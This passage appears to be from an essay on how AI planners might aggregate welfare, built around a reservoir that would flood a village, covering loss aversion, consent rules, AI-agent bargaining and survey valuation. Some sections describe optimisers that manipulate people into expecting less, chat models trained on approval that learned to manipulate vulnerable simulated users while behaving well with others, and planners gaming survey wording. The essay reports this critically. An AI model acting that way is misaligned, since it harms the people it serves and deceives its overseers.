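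Most of the gain from the higher age goes to the pension system, which is €6,358 better off per worker. Real reforms usually also cut the pensions of people who retire before the new age. With that cut, the totals are the same, but the average worker loses €2,379 if π is 0 and €1,268 if π is 1.

Taken literally, simple loss aversion implies that the government should raise the normal retirement age as far as it can. Reck and Seibold give several reasons not to. Workers might not believe that 80 is a normal age to retire. They may also have a reference point for income, and a higher normal age can make an early retiree's income feel too low. Reck and Seibold estimate that about 13% of the people who retire at exactly 65 would otherwise have stopped earlier, which suggests some loss aversion over income. Including it reduces the gain from the reform to €2,713 if π is 1 and leaves it at about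 €7,600 if π is 0. If that share were instead between 18% and 40%, the reform would be harmful at π = 1 and beneficial at π = 0. So the two views of loss aversion can disagree once a planner counts both early and late retirees.

### An optimiser that can lower expectations

A system that maximised such an objective could raise its score by getting people to expect less. Before building the reservoir, the planner might tell the villagers that the flooding was already decided, close the school and stop repairing the road, until they no longer thought of the valley as theirs. If that removed all their loss aversion, the recorded loss would fall from $80,000 to $30,000 per household, even though the villagers would lose the same homes.

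The campaign would add $5 million × π to the value of building. At π = 1, a planner that would otherwise leave the valley alone would run the campaign and then build, as long as the campaign cost less than $4.5 million. At π = 0, the campaign would add nothing, because the planner already ignores loss aversion. But if the planner had to buy the homes from willing sellers, it would regard the owners' reluctance to sell as a mistake and have a reason to talk them out of it.

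Under simple loss aversion, this incentive ends when nobody feels a loss. However, Reck and Seibold proved that we can't tell from people's choices whether they have simple loss aversion or also enjoy exceeding their reference point. If they do enjoy it and π is 1, lowering expectations always raises welfare, without limit. The model also leaves out the distress of learning that one should expect less, which may be much of what the villagers would suffer.

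In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled a person's preferences as something that an AI system's actions can change, and compared eight ways of defining the system's objective. A system that evaluates each moment by the person's preferences at that moment may have an incentive to make the person easier to satisfy. A system that keeps to the person's initial preferences has no such incentive, but it also ignores changes of mind that the person would welcome. Carroll and colleagues concluded that every definition they considered either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

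The risk also appears in training. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chat models to win approval from simulated users, and some of the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behave well with the others.

For the reservoir, a developer could measure every loss from the reference point the villagers had before the planner acted. This would keep the figure at $80,000 and remove the reason for the campaign, but it would also ignore the effect of honest warnings. If the city announced the flood 40 years ahead, young families could settle elsewhere, and the people still in the valley might have accepted leaving by then. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should govern a system's influence on preferences directly, so that people endorse the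 resulting changes on reflection, with accurate beliefs and without manipulation. These conditions would distinguish the early announcement from the campaign of neglect, even if both lowered the villagers' expectations by the same amount.

### Whether behaviour can reveal the bias

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that a system can't work out people's biases from behaviour alone, however much data it has. A system with only behavioural data therefore still needs someone to choose π. They divided the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, the procedure (including biases) that turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and for any R, some p would produce exactly the same behaviour.

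Suppose a villager turns down $75,000 for her home. She may value it at $80,000 and be choosing correctly. She may value it at $30,000 but weigh losses 2.67 times as heavily as gains. Or she may want to leave and always pick the option she likes least. Each explanation can be specified in enough detail to fit every choice she has ever made.

The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation of a person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest possible one. These include the explanation that the person is right about everything and the explanation that they always do the opposite of what they want. A realistic account, with human values and a particular set of human biases, is probably more complicated, so preferring simplicity would tend to count against it.

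Reck and Seibold give a less exotic example, which they call gain discounting. People who weighed losses correctly but gave too little weight to gains would make the same choices. In the village, the mistaken answer would then be the $30,000 rather than the $80,000. A planner that set π to 0 to remove the bias would record a loss of $80,000 per household and reject the reservoir. So the planner has to choose π and also decide which answer is mistaken. Reck and Seibold favor loss aversion as the explanation, partly because of evidence from psychology and brain imaging rather than from choices.

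The theorem applies to observers who have nothing but behaviour, and the main reply to it is that researchers can add other data or assumptions. If a villager refused $12 for a voucher that she could only exchange for $10, an analyst who knew its value would know that she was making a mistake. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2019 that a system that knows what people want in some tasks can learn how they err in those tasks, and use this to infer what they want in others. But this still requires an assumption that the villager makes the same mistake about her home as about a voucher. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that assumptions of this kind can solve the problem, and call them normative because no amount of behaviour can establish them.

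### Whether there is an unbiased preference to find

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to correcting preferences for bias at all. They argue that economists who do this picture each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The correction is supposed to recover what the inner agent wants, but psychologists have given no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

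They imagine a customer in a cafeteria who has perfect knowledge, attention, reasoning and self-control, but ordinary human feelings. He might still want cake more when it is at the front of the counter. He hasn't miscalculated or overlooked anything, and good reasoning doesn't require him to want cake equally wherever it is, so there is no error to correct. Similarly, a villager could know everything about the reservoir and still feel differently about her home depending on whether she thought of it as hers to keep or something she had to buy back.

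Bernheim and Rangel can partly avoid this objection because they don't claim to uncover hidden preferences. They take guidance from choices "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". The objection applies more strongly to Reck and Seibold's method. At π = 0, welfare is whatever people would choose in a situation with no reference point, and Reck and Seibold accept that such choices would be hard to observe. If Infante and colleagues are right, the villagers may have no settled preferences for that situation.

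Many corrections don't depend on an inner agent. If a villager refuses to sell because she wrongly believes that the compensation is taxable, the planner can tell her the truth and ask again, so she can confirm or reject the correction herself. But if she knows the facts, understands that she is giving losses extra weight and still wants $80,000, the planner has no further mistake to show her and could enter $30,000 only by overruling her.

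## Limits, consent and bargaining in place of a sum

Even at $80,000 a home, enough small gains elsewhere can outweigh the villagers' losses in a sum. The village would lose $8 million, so the reservoir would fail the test if the city had 50,000 households gaining $150 each, but pass if it had 54,000. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the size of the city shouldn't determine whether the reservoir is built. They would guarantee each person a minimum level of welfare, require consent, make the city bargain with the villagers, or have the planner follow norms that both sides could accept.

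### Why numbers might not settle it

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up welfare treats a society as if it were one person. Someone who sits through a painful dental treatment gets the healthy teeth as well as the pain, but a villager who loses her home so that a city can have water doesn't get the water.

In T. M. Scanlon's version, published in 1998, the test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as the technician's. In the valley, this means comparing one household's home with another household's $150.

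Giving the villagers extra weight doesn't answer this objection. If the planner valued each home at $30,000 and multiplied the villagers' losses by ten, it would reject the reservoir for the present city but build it for any city of more than 200,000 households.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that people are unlikely ever to agree on one scale for ranking all consequences. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that value has several dimensions, and that gains in some can't make up for falling below a critical threshold in another. This is a definition of value rather than a finding, and it doesn't specify where the thresholds lie.

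The main difficulty for this view is that numbers sometimes do seem to matter. A planner that only compared one person's loss with another's would save one person from death rather than a million people from losing a leg. Many philosophers who sympathise with Scanlon therefore let numbers count when the losses are similarly serious. These philosophers could support building the reservoir if it would save 200 city families from losing their own homes. Their approach requires somebody to judge which losses are similar enough.

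### A floor under each person's welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the sum but restrict it. If Uₙ is person n's welfare, wₙ that person's weight and bₙ a floor, the planner's problem is to

maximise Σ wₙUₙ, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n.

They proved that the solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ. The extra weight ηₙ is zero for anyone above their floor and can be positive only for people the planner would otherwise push below it.

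Suppose a chat model can answer bluntly or gently. Each blunt answer is worth 1 more than a gentle one to 90% of users and 4 less to the other 10%. Blunt answers therefore raise average welfare by 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so a model that maximised the plain sum would always be blunt. This would leave each minority user 2 worse off than if the model tossed a coin each time. If the floor limits that loss to 1, the model can be blunt only 75% of the time, and the gain in average welfare over the coin toss falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The extra weight is also 0.125, which raises the minority's weight from 0.1 to 0.225. At that weight, the majority's gains and the minority's losses balance, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.225 × 4.

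The extra weight also measures how much the protection reduces average welfare. Lowering the floor by one unit would raise average welfare by 0.125. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that as floors rise, each additional unit reduces average welfare by at least as much as the one before.

They tested the method on the 2,387 people in their chat data, describing each response by 15 features. Like the plain sum, ordinary RLHF and a lottery among labellers left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, and average welfare dropped further as the floor approached the coin-toss level. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose floors restricted the model. Removing one of them from the data would have benefited everyone else. However, estimates of how one person's participation affects another were noisy. Estimates from two random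 halves of each person's answers correlated at only 0.39.

The guarantee also covers only the utilities that the researchers estimated. If a person's main concern isn't among the 15 features, the model can harm her without breaching her floor.

A floor's effect on the village depends on where the planner sets it. The table assumes that the planner pays no compensation and values each home at $30,000, which makes the plain sum favour building.

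| Floor for every person | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| As well off as with a coin toss between building and not building | Tosses the coin |
| Loses at most 5% of the most they could gain over a coin toss | Builds with a probability of 52.5% |
| As well off as with a lottery among all households | Builds with a probability of 99.8% |
| As well off as today | Leaves the valley alone |

The odd results in the first three rows arise because this is a single decision on which the two sides want opposite things. A chat model makes many decisions, so it can give way to a person on one question and not on another. That flexibility has a drawback for the villagers because the floor applies to a person's total welfare. A planner with many decisions to make could flood a villager's home and compensate her with cheaper electricity and a better clinic.

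A softer version lets people bear a loss if others gain enough from it. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a parameter γ for public spirit, from 0 to 1, and require that

(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × average gain.

At $30,000 a home, the reservoir's average net gain is about $90 per household, so the planner could build it only if γ were at least 0.997, meaning that the villagers cared almost exclusively about the average. At $80,000 a home, the average gain is negative, and no value of γ would justify building it.

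### Asking what people can accept

Someone can prefer one option and still find another acceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of collective consent on this distinction. Each person reports a utility for every option and says which ones they accept. A rule then returns the set of options to which society consents. The set may be empty. If it contains several options, choosing among them is a later decision.

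Under the simplest rule, a proposal passes if a fixed share of people accept it. Dong and colleagues think the right share depends on the application and might be 40% in one setting and 90% in another. If every city household accepts the reservoir, 99.8% of all households do, so it passes at almost any threshold below 100%.

Another rule gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group of s people out of n can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than a share 1 − s/n of the options to it. So 20 people in 100 could block an option they find unacceptable if they all preferred more than 80% of the options to it. This protects minorities but can let through options that hardly anyone accepts. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a variant, the approval-weighted veto core, which divides s by the number of people who accept the option instead of by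 n. If the other 80 people all accept it, the threshold for the 20 falls from 80% to 75%. Under this variant, an option cannot receive consent if fewer than half accept it.

The village is too small for either veto to help much. With two options on the list, the villagers prefer only half the list to the reservoir, and even under the variant they would need to prefer more than 99.8% of it. Even if they ranked the reservoir last, that would take a list of at least 501 options. Whoever draws up the list can therefore change the villagers' power, for example by splitting "no reservoir" into hundreds of slightly different plans.

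A third principle helps them more. Dong and colleagues argue that if some option is acceptable to everyone, society shouldn't consent to one that isn't. They apply this by comparing options in pairs. An option gets a point from each person who accepts it but not its rival, and from each person who accepts neither but prefers it. People who accept both options give neither a point.

Suppose that all the villagers reject the reservoir and that most city households want the water but can accept doing without it. Leaving the valley alone then gets 100 points, one per village household. The reservoir gets a point only from each city household that finds life without it unacceptable. If fewer than 100 do, the reservoir loses on consent, even though 99.8% of households prefer it. Unlike a vote, this method separates people who would mind an outcome from people who couldn't accept it. But it is easy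 to exploit, because the result would reverse if 101 city households claimed that they couldn't manage without the reservoir. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully and leave strategic answers to later research.

The researchers tested the rules on election surveys, artificial data, choices about kidneys and self-driving cars, and 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI responses to an ethical question. In 50 of the 319 cases, a simple majority threshold accepted a response that a united minority was large enough to veto. The proportional veto, used by itself, accepted a response without majority support in 52 cases. The approval-weighted version made neither mistake in any dataset, as the proofs guarantee. But for kidneys and cars, the researchers used estimated preferences to infer what people would accept, so those tests show how the rules behave but provide little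 evidence of what people would actually consent to.

### Letting AI agents bargain

Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, the winners only need to be able to compensate the losers, whereas bargaining requires them to do it. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if it is clear who holds a right and bargaining costs nothing, people can settle conflicts such as pollution through private deals that leave both sides better off. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually costs too much.

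Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI agents could remove most of that cost. Each person would have an agent that knew their circumstances and negotiated for them. A delivery lorry's agent might face a higher price for using a street where a child has asthma, and either pay it or take another route. A developer's agent would have to find a price at which every homeowner agreed to a new building. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents to make bargaining much cheaper, but point out that greater efficiency doesn't determine who gets the gains.

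If the villagers hold the right to the valley, the city can't buy out the ten households that refuse to sell. If the city holds it, the villagers can't afford to stop the project. So even with free bargaining, whoever assigns the right decides the outcome. Krier accepts this, calling the starting allocation a constitutional choice, and would begin with existing legal rights and change them through democratic politics.

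Krier also leaves open whether an agent should correct its owner's biases. If it did, bargaining could become another way of overruling the owner. A villager's agent that treated her endowment effect as a mistake might sell her home for $40,000 when she would have refused anything under $80,000.

Cheap negotiation doesn't guarantee that the city can raise the money either. Each household has a reason to understate how much it wants the water and let the others pay. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a similar problem among firms that automate jobs. Even if negotiating is free, each firm gains by staying out of an agreement that would benefit them all. The city could tax its residents instead, but their contributions would no longer be voluntary.

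Bargains also reflect wealth. As Krier acknowledges, a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now. The quality of each person's agent may also affect the outcome. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models traded goods for 69 of the company's employees for a week. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that stronger models got better prices and that people with weaker agents didn't notice. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated consumer sales.

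But a more capable agent doesn't always bargain harder. In the simulated supply-chain deals of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal as the buyer, while the more capable GPT-5.2 earned $2,059 because it left more for the seller. A villager would want to know whether her agent was pursuing her interests or an even split. Krier proposes publicly funded agents for people who can't afford good ones, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. Neither remedy changes how much money people have. And if a weak agent costs the villager only a few per cent, that matters much less than who holds the right, which makes the difference between $30,000 and $80,000.

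Agents may do more good by negotiating over more than money. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that bargaining over several resources can benefit both sides in ways that splitting a single sum can't. A household that refuses any amount of money might accept a lower dam, or a new village higher up the valley where it could keep its neighbours.

### When a few people refuse

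With a gain of $150 per city household, the deal would fail even if every village household accepted $80,000. Suppose instead that the reservoir were worth $200 to each city household, or $10 million in total. The city could pay every village household $80,000 and still be $2 million better off, so only the ten refusals would stop the deal. Some of the ten may be sincere, while others may be holding out for a larger share of the $2 million.

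One of Krier's three suggestions for discouraging bluffing is a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept and software turns the answers into one offer to the developer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, since everyone gets the same price and a high figure may make the deal fail. That is true only if the owners' answers don't affect the price. If the club charged the highest figure entered, the owner who wanted $80,000 could enter $95,000 and raise everybody's payment, including her own. If the developer fixes the price in advance, owners have no reason to lie, but one honest refusal still blocks the project.

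Another suggestion is an annual tax on the price an owner claims. At a rate of 1%, an owner who claimed $10 million to block a project would owe $100,000 a year. The tax would discourage bluffing, but a villager who sincerely wouldn't leave for less than $1 million would owe $10,000 a year for being attached to her home.

Krier would also make anyone who vetoes a project reimburse the people who lose by the veto. In the original case, the village would owe the city $7.5 million, or $75,000 per household. The villagers can pay only $30,000 each, so they would have to drop the veto. This rule in effect transfers the right to the valley from the village to the city and turns a question about willingness to accept (WTA) into one about willingness to pay (WTP).

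Compulsory purchase by governments has long been the usual answer to holdouts. Some governments pay more than the market price because the owners didn't choose to sell. In England, people who lose their homes this way can get an extra 10% of the home's value, up to a limit. India's land acquisition law of 2013 requires compensation of at least twice the market value. When a private company wants the land, the law also requires the consent of 80% of the affected families.

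Suppose that the market price of a village home is $60,000. The English premium would bring the payment to $66,000, which is less than even the willing households want. Doubling the price would bring it to $120,000, or $12 million in all, and the city wouldn't go ahead even if it stood to gain $10 million. A payment of $80,000 would satisfy the ninety and leave the city better off, but the ten would still have to leave against their will. A premium works well against bluffing, because an owner can't raise the payment by refusing, and it makes the city show that its gains cover the price. But it doesn't secure the consent of owners who sincerely refuse to sell.

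Defenders of compulsory purchase can reply that consent to the rule matters more than consent to each use of it. Villagers also rely on roads, railways and pipes that cross other people's land. They might accept a general power to buy land for important public works, with generous compensation, even though they would object to its use on their own land.

### Norms that people could agree on

That reply is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose for AI in general. They argue that the people affected should negotiate standards for each role that an AI system fills, and that developers should build the system to meet those standards instead of targeting people's combined preferences. Preferences would still provide evidence of what people care about, and a system could add them up where the standards allowed it.

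Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted stories. A system that maximised users' preferences would provide it. They suggest that copyright holders might instead have a veto, because respecting them requires taking their claims to their work seriously. Everyone might also endorse such a veto after thinking through its costs and benefits.

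For a water planner, the standards might be to look for alternatives before flooding anyone's home, to listen to the residents, to rehouse them together and to pay them more than the market price. The planner would then compare only the schemes that met these standards. If the pipeline was affordable, the planner might never consider the reservoir. If there was no alternative, the standards would still have to specify whether a city's need for water could justify evicting people, and the villagers and the city would probably disagree about that.

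Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have several answers to the worry that people won't agree. Where a system barely affects outsiders, each group can run its own. Elsewhere, developers can use the norms that people would agree to under fair conditions, which also avoids the burden of real negotiations. And people may find it easier to agree on norms than on a way of comparing everyone's welfare. This last claim is plausible, since societies with deep moral disagreements share traffic rules and property law, but the paper doesn't test it. The reservoir is the hardest kind of case for this approach, because it does outsiders a lot of harm and the two sides can't each adopt their own plan. The ten households have already said no, so if the planner relies on a hypothetical agreement, someone has to decide what they would have agreed to.

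### Who sets the baseline and the threshold

Like Kaldor's test, all these limits can favour whatever already exists, even if it is unfair. If the reservoir had already been built, a floor at today's level of welfare would protect the city's water supply, and a bargain would begin from the city's ownership, even if the city had taken the land by force. The owners of a factory that had polluted a river for decades could likewise claim that cleaner water would push them below their floor.

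One reply is to choose a baseline that doesn't depend on history, such as a decent home and income for everyone. That would remove the factory's excuse, but it would let the planner flood the village once it had rehoused everyone decently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask for an agreement from a fair starting position. That is a better standard than the present one, but it requires a theory of fairness. Defenders of limits can add that adding up money values doesn't avoid the problem, since the choice between WTP and WTA is also a choice about rights.

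Somebody also has to choose the level of a floor, the share of people whose consent is enough or the size of a premium. Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that this concentrates power in whoever chooses, but reply that developers who use RLHF already make a similar choice when they recruit labellers, because the mix of labellers determines how much each group's preferences count. An explicit floor at least gives people a number to dispute. This helps the villagers only if they have a say in setting it. If the floor were set by majority vote, the city would still outvote them by 500 to 1.

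## Whether answers and behaviour show what people value

A planner that puts $150 into its objective for each city household and $80,000 for most village homes relies on people's answers to survey questions. Economists have argued for decades about how much such answers mean. The alternative is to watch what people do, which is cheaper for AI developers because they can record millions of clicks without surveying anyone. But people do things they wouldn't choose on reflection, and a system trained on their behaviour may learn to encourage those things.

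### Saying and paying

Researchers can check an answer by comparing it with what people pay when the money is real. In a common procedure, a person names the most she would pay for a product and then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she has to buy the product at that price, and otherwise she can't buy it. She does best to name her true maximum, because a lower figure could make her miss a purchase she wanted and a higher one could make her overpay.

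*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay (WTP). Hypothetical WTP was 21% higher on average, a gap that researchers call hypothetical bias. Direct questions about price were more accurate than indirect methods, such as choices between packages. Marketing researchers had expected the reverse, because choosing feels more like shopping. For everyday goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that direct questions overstate real WTP by 9% and indirect methods by 19%. For specialty goods, which buyers go to great lengths to find, the figures are 28% and 40%.

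If the city's households overstated their WTP by 21%, the reservoir would be worth $6.2 million to them instead of $7.5 million. The planner would then reject it if the average village household lost more than $62,000, instead of $75,000. But the 21% comes from consumer goods, which each person can choose whether to buy, and it may not apply to a reservoir. It also doesn't cover willingness to accept (WTA), the figure that matters most for the village.

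### The dispute after the Exxon Valdez spill

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil off Alaska. One estimate put the loss to people who used the area for recreation at $4 million. Many Americans who would never go there also cared about the damage, and Alaska's government commissioned a contingent valuation survey to measure how much. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, recalls that the survey put the public's willingness to pay to avoid a similar spill at about $3 billion, and that Exxon settled for roughly that amount. Exxon also paid for research into the method's weaknesses.

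The best-known evidence against the method comes from a survey about birds dying in oil. Respondents said they would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. This scope insensitivity suggests that they were expressing general goodwill towards birds, or buying the good feeling of having helped, rather than valuing a particular outcome. In *Contingent Valuation*, Diamond and Hausman (1994) proposed a stricter check, the adding-up test. The amount a person would pay for two things together should equal what she would pay for the first plus what she would pay for the second after buying the first. They knew of no survey that had passed this test.

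Eighteen years later, in a third article called *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) concluded that respondents often have no stable preferences about such goods and invent their answers "on the fly". Hausman argued that governments should give the surveys no weight until researchers solve these problems.

Carson replies that the bird survey also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. A professional ecologist might have treated those as much the same. When Michael Hanemann repeated the survey with losses of 1% and 10%, people would pay considerably more to prevent the larger one. Carson had found 30 other tests in which WTP rose with the size of the good. In two large face-to-face surveys, one about chemical deposits off Los Angeles and one about an Australian conservation zone, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme.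 Students in one experiment failed the adding-up test with coffee and pizza, so failing it doesn't distinguish survey answers from ordinary purchases.

Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods...*, found that 54% of 111 studies failed the scope test, which checks whether willingness to pay (WTP) rises with the amount of the good. For 21 studies, they could calculate a scope elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which WTP rises when the good gets 1% bigger. It was below 0.1 in nine of them and above 0.5 in only three. At an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the good raises WTP by 7%, and at 0.5 by 41%.

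BP, the oil company behind the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, funded the book in which that review appeared. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, objects that the review left out surveys asking each person about several sizes of a good, and that nobody has an objective standard for how large the elasticity should be. Whitehead had worked for Florida on a damage study for its case against BP, and Carson led the economic part of the government's Exxon Valdez assessment. Economists with a client on one side or the other therefore produced much of the evidence in this dispute. Both sides agree that answers to some surveys are nearly insensitive to scope. Carson attributes this to poor design, unfamiliar small risks and programmes with many parts, while Hausman thinks that better design won't fix it.

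A planner that searched for the highest total could exploit this insensitivity by accident. Suppose a city household would pay $150 for the whole reservoir and the elasticity is 0.1. The household would say $119 if asked about a reservoir a tenth of the size. A planner that split the project into ten parts, surveyed people about each one and added up the answers would record a benefit of $1,190 per household for the same water. Carson's advice is to ask about the complete package the government might provide. This works when officials put forward one plan, but an AI planner might generate thousands and would need some other guard against counting the same benefit repeatedly.

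### When the answer could cost something

Carson accepts that people overstate their willingness to pay (WTP) when they know their answers will have no effect. In a review of experiments on this, the median ratio of hypothetical to real WTP was 1.35. But Carson argues that in a good survey, respondents believe that the government may act on their answers and that everybody will have to pay if it does, so they have a reason to answer carefully. Researchers call such a survey consequential.

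Carson and colleagues compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to a lake or how much more they pay for a house with cleaner air. In 616 comparisons, survey values were on average 0.89 times the values inferred from behaviour. Published results tended to show either close agreement or a very large gap, which Carson takes as a sign that economists could pick results to suit their position. These comparisons cover only goods that people use. People don't travel to a wilderness they only want to know is there, so their behaviour doesn't show how much they value it. Ballots come closest to testing such values. In a few American cases where a survey used nearly the same wording as a real ballot proposition, it predicted the vote well.

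Whitehead and colleagues cite an experiment by Carson, Theodore Groves and John List as further support for consequential surveys. Participants voted on whether everyone in their group should pay for a good, and the researchers varied the chance that the vote would be binding. As long as there was some chance, people voted much as they did when the vote was certain to be binding.

In 2025, Whitehead and colleagues re-analysed data from older surveys and got less encouraging results. They ran 52 tests of whether WTP differed in the direction theory predicts, such as being higher for a larger reduction in health risk. The difference was statistically significant in 60% and 73% of the tests with two methods that smooth out irregular votes, and in 26% to 38% with the usual fitted curves. The researchers warn against relying on the smoothing methods alone, because those methods make the estimates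 look more precise than they are. Their simplest estimate of mean WTP was negative or indistinguishable from zero in 28% of the data sets.

The problems arise partly because one yes-or-no answer from each person contains very little information, and the average survey had only 433 respondents. They shrink as samples grow. In one study that Whitehead and colleagues cite, single questions failed the scope test while a series of yes-or-no questions passed it. This makes Hausman's advice to ignore every such survey look too strong. But Carson's defence applies to surveys made with unusual care, such as the Exxon Valdez questionnaire, which ran to 39 pages plus maps and photographs. A planner that sends people a quick question on their phones can't rely on that defence.

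### Prices that depend on the question

An irrelevant number, called an anchor, can influence people's answers. In an experiment that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price and said whether they would pay it for various products. They then made real bids. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth bid $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth $16. Yet the same students consistently bid more for the better of two similar products. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because the differences between a person's valuations made sense although their overall level was partly accidental. Later experiments by other economists found weaker effects.

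Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that coherent arbitrariness may explain why choices between packages overstated willingness to pay (WTP) more than direct questions did. A respondent might make the first choice almost at random and then keep later choices consistent with it. An analyst would see stable preferences and have no reason to doubt the WTP they imply.

Environmental surveys also show signs of anchoring. When one group of critics split a survey's respondents by whether they had seen high or low costs, those who had seen high costs appeared willing to pay more. Whitehead considers this analysis selective, since the survey's designers had meant its full range of costs to be used together. But Whitehead's own work on another survey found a 36% chance that a respondent had ignored the cost, and allowing for this halved the estimated willingness to pay.

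Anchoring is a particular risk in the village, because people who have never sold a home to make way for a reservoir have little experience to draw on. If the planner's first question mentioned $40,000, the villagers might give lower figures than if it had mentioned $120,000. A planner that both writes the questions and maximises the total could find that some wordings produce better scores. Its developers should set the questions in advance or have someone else write them.

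### People who change their answers

Comparisons avoid some of these problems because they don't ask for an amount, but people don't always answer the same comparison the same way twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the order of the patients and their features shuffled.

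When nearly everybody agreed about a pair of patients, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In one such pair, the first patient had 25 years to gain and two elderly dependants, while the second had waited longer but had 20 years to gain and one dependant. The two studies were small, with 19 and 52 participants. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

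People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain those answers. People were also less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar claims, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

If the changes are random, they usually don't alter which option wins in a large sample. Suppose that people split 60 to 40 over a pair and that 15% of the answers on each side are reversed. The survey would show a split of 57 to 43, with the same winner. But random errors can still outnumber the answers of a small group. If just 1% of the city's 50,000 households answered wrongly about the reservoir, that would be 500 households, five times as many as live in the village.

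But some of the changes are probably not random. In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, and found that 6% to 20% of answers changed, depending on the pair. They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed. Some participants had started to use fewer of the patients' features, while others seemed to vary unpredictably. Models trained on the least stable participants had error rates 5% to 16% higher than those trained on the most stable, and their predictions got worse over time.

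A developer would want to ignore a change in how someone answers if it came from tiredness and follow it if it came from further thought, but Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show the cause. Someone who considers fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what matters to her, or she may just want to finish. Asking for reasons would help, and so would repeating the questions after a few months, which few projects do. In the heart-transplant study, for instance, the objective came from 26 people's answers to a single survey.

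### Why it pays to exaggerate

The errors so far are honest ones, but someone who knows that a planner will add up everyone's answers also has a reason to lie. Suppose three friends are choosing between a Thai restaurant and a pizzeria. Ana would gain 3 from the Thai restaurant, and Ben and Cal would each gain 2 from the pizzeria. If they answer honestly, the pizzeria wins by 4 to 3. If Ana instead claims a gain of 5, they go to the Thai restaurant, which leaves her 3 better off and Ben and Cal 4 worse off between them.

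Ben and Cal can exaggerate too, and without a limit the decision goes to whoever names the biggest number. If the highest allowed answer is 10, all three say 10 and the sum becomes a majority vote, which doesn't show how much anyone cares. One remedy is to make anyone whose answer changes the outcome pay for the loss this causes the others. Ana would have to pay 4 to gain 3, so she would tell the truth. But this would only work if the friends measured their gains in money, and it would favour people who can afford to pay.

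Suppose every household in the village honestly wanted $70,000 for its home. The total would be $7 million, and the planner would build. If a single household claimed $600,000 instead, the total would rise to $7.53 million and the valley would be saved. That household gives up nothing by lying if the city won't pay compensation. City households could respond by each adding a dollar to their stated WTP, which would raise their total by $50,000, enough for the planner to build after all.

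People can also have a reason to understate how much they value something. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson predicted that if people had to pay what they said a public good was worth to them, they would claim to want it less and leave the cost to others. Carson thinks the evidence supports both predictions. People overstate when saying yes costs them nothing, such as when a charity asks whether they would donate to a possible campaign, and if anything they understate when they expect to pay. A yes-or-no question about a compulsory tax leaves little room for either, but it also limits each person's influence to one vote. That would disadvantage the villagers, whose case depends on how much each of them stands to lose.

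### What behaviour leaves out

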